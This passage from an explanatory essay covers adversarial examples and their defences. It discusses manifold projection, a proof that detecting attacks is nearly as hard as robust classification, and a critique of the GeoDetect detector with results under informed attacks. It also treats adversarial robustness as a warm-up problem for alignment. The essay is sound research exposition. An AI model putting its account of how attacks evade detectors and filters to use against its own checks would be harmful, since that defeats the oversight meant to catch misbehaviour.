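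Goodfellow's example shows that failures can be dangerous even if they occupy a tiny or zero volume, but it doesn't show that volume is always uninformative. The main text's intuition works near photographs where Ford and colleagues' flat-boundary formula holds, because more errors under added noise then mean that the nearest error is closer to the photograph. It fails for the shares of the whole box that Baluta and colleagues counted for trojans.

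How much weight attacks deserve also depends on how often they happen. Suppose a defence costs *a* percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains *b* points under attack. If a share *q* of inputs comes from attackers, the defence reduces the total number of errors when

$$q>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

For one defence that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the threshold was 7.1%. In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, training on pixel-space attacks lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about 11 points and raised it on attacked images by about 45, which gives a threshold of about 20%. The formula counts every error as equally harmful. If an error under attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold in the second case falls to about 0.25%.

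Gilmer and colleagues add that a defence which makes more errors on ordinary images helps an attacker who submits ordinary images until the model misclassifies one. They therefore recommend assuming that a higher test error makes a system less secure, unless someone shows otherwise for a particular threat.

### Moving images back to the manifold

If a filter could catch unnatural inputs, the behaviour of the network behind it would matter less. One approach is to replace each image with the nearest one that a generator *G* can produce and to classify the replacement:

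$$\hat z=\arg\min_z\lVert x-G(z)\rVert,\qquad \text{answer}=f\bigl(G(\hat z)\bigr).$$

This is called projection. A detector uses the same calculation but rejects the image if the remaining distance $\lVert x-G(\hat z)\rVert$ exceeds a threshold.

Projecting inputs onto the manifold should work well if the generator is exact. On the synthetic letters of Stutz and colleagues, the closest point on the manifold to an adversarial example was almost always the original image, so projection would have undone most attacks. An attacker could then succeed only through errors on the manifold, which were rare on the Squiggles curves.

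Learned generators are much less precise. Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder altered CIFAR-10 photographs about 26 times as much as a typical attack does. A detector based on it would have to accept distances of roughly that size to avoid rejecting ordinary photographs. An attack can change the distance to any fixed surface by at most its own length, so it would barely affect the distance the detector measures. Projection would remove the attacker's change along with much of the photograph's real detail, leaving the classifier with a poor reconstruction.

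Several early defences relied on the off-manifold idea. PixelDefend, whose density model reliably recognised noisy photographs, moves images towards higher probability under that model before classifying them. Kindermans and Staats write that defences built on the off-manifold idea have a poor record, although their own experiment supports the view that most blatant errors are off-manifold. Other kinds of defence also had problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers by Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye in 2017 and 2018 showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

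A filter and a classifier together are another function from images to answers, so attackers who know about the filter can look for images that pass it and still mislead the classifier. Testing only with attacks designed for the unprotected classifier gives little evidence of how well the combination resists these attackers.

### Why detecting attacks is hard

Florian Tramèr, a computer security researcher, proved that reliably detecting small changes to an image is nearly as hard as classifying the changed image correctly. A system that can either classify an image or reject it protects a photograph *x* up to a distance *r* if it classifies *x* correctly and, for every image within *r* of *x*, either gives the same class or rejects the image.

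One can turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects an input and resists changes of up to *r*/2. Given an altered image *x′*, the new classifier searches all images within *r*/2 of *x′* for one that the old system accepts, and outputs the class the old system gives that image. If *x′* is within *r*/2 of the photograph, the search succeeds because the photograph is in range and the old system accepts it. Any other accepted image in range is at most *r*/2 + *r*/2 = *r* from the photograph, so its class is also correct.

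The search could take an astronomically long time, so the proof does not provide a practical classifier. But it shows that if a detector is reliable for changes of up to 8/255, then a classifier exists that is equally reliable for changes of up to 4/255. Since robust classification has improved slowly, a claim of nearly perfect detection against informed attackers needs strong evidence.

The argument concerns the worst image near a photograph, so it does not imply that typical static is hard to reject. Meinke and Hein's method rejects static with a guarantee, because static is so far from photographs that even a crude density estimate is enough to separate them. A filter is therefore a realistic answer to the objection for the whole box, but it does not make the problem easier for a local box.

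### A recent detector

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) revived detection by distance for models that process images and text together, such as CLIP. These models convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. GeoDetect compares a new image's embedding with those of up to 128 clean images. One version uses the average distance to the ten nearest embeddings. Another uses the image's local intrinsic dimension, estimated by maximum likelihood from neighbour distances at several layers of the model.

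The paper supports this with a theorem that off-manifold embeddings are on average further from random clean embeddings than the originals were. The theorem's main condition, that attacked embeddings are at least three times as far from the manifold as clean ones, does not guarantee this result. If clean points lie along a line and cluster around its middle, moving a point from near the end to just above the middle takes it off the line but brings it closer to most of the others. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

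The detector often did extremely well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the model and the detector and tried to keep the detector's score normal, but who didn't have the particular clean images it would use for comparison. The table shows how well the detector separated clean from attacked images in the Flickr30k collection when the attack changed only the image. As before, 50% is guessing. ALBEF and TCL are two other models of this type.

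| Model | Neighbour distance, ordinary attack | Neighbour distance, informed attack | Local dimension, ordinary attack | Local dimension, informed attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, convolutional | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| CLIP, transformer | 100% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| ALBEF | 99.75% | 51.38% | 94.99% | 71.78% |
| TCL | 96.10% | 51.27% | 90.88% | 77.15% |

Two of the four results for neighbour distance under informed attacks are barely better than guessing, which contradicts the paper's description of the method as robust to informed attackers. Local dimension did better on COCO, another collection, where it stayed between 84% and 95% under informed attacks. But in one Flickr30k case it fell well below 50%, so attacked images looked more normal than clean ones on this measure.

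A detector can be hard to use even if its separation is above 90%. For ALBEF on COCO, local dimension had a separation of 91.80% under the ordinary attack, but catching 95% of the attacked images meant flagging 35.88% of the clean ones. If one input in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise more than 350 false alarms for each attack it caught.

The neighbour-distance detector missed some attacks that were not designed to evade it. When the attack targeted TCL's combined representation of image and text, the separation on Flickr30k was only 32.89%. This version of the detector examines only the image embedding, which had apparently stayed close to the clean ones. Whether an input counts as off-manifold here depends on which layer of which model one examines, just as it depends on the choice of generator for pixels.

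### A small version of the alignment problem

Salvatore and colleagues give unnatural inputs a much larger role. They call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment, the task of making AI systems act according to human values and intentions. In both cases, designers want good behaviour across an enormous space of inputs but can check only a tiny part of it. They warn that alignment may be even harder, since researchers have worked on adversarial examples for more than a decade without solving them.

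The Go experiments give this warning some support. Although KataGo was far better than any human at Go and its designers had a precise definition of winning, targeted training did not remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues conclude that even superhuman systems may have surprising failure modes. An opponent found this one by searching, and search by a persistent user or under a misaligned objective might also bring a system into situations that its designers never tested.

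A warm-up problem should also teach methods that carry over to the harder one, but the results are discouraging. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced small, bounded changes as a toy problem in the hope that its solutions would generalise. The best solutions, which trained networks directly on the bounded changes, don't seem to generalise to other kinds of attack. Goodfellow still defends such work as basic research that may later be useful for security.

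Salvatore and colleagues stress that the changes that fool networks do not fool humans, but Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which such changes did fool people who had little time to look. They add that camouflage and disguises also deceive people. If people also fail when someone chooses inputs to mislead them, perfect behaviour over the whole input space is a higher standard than anyone applies to a human guard or driver.
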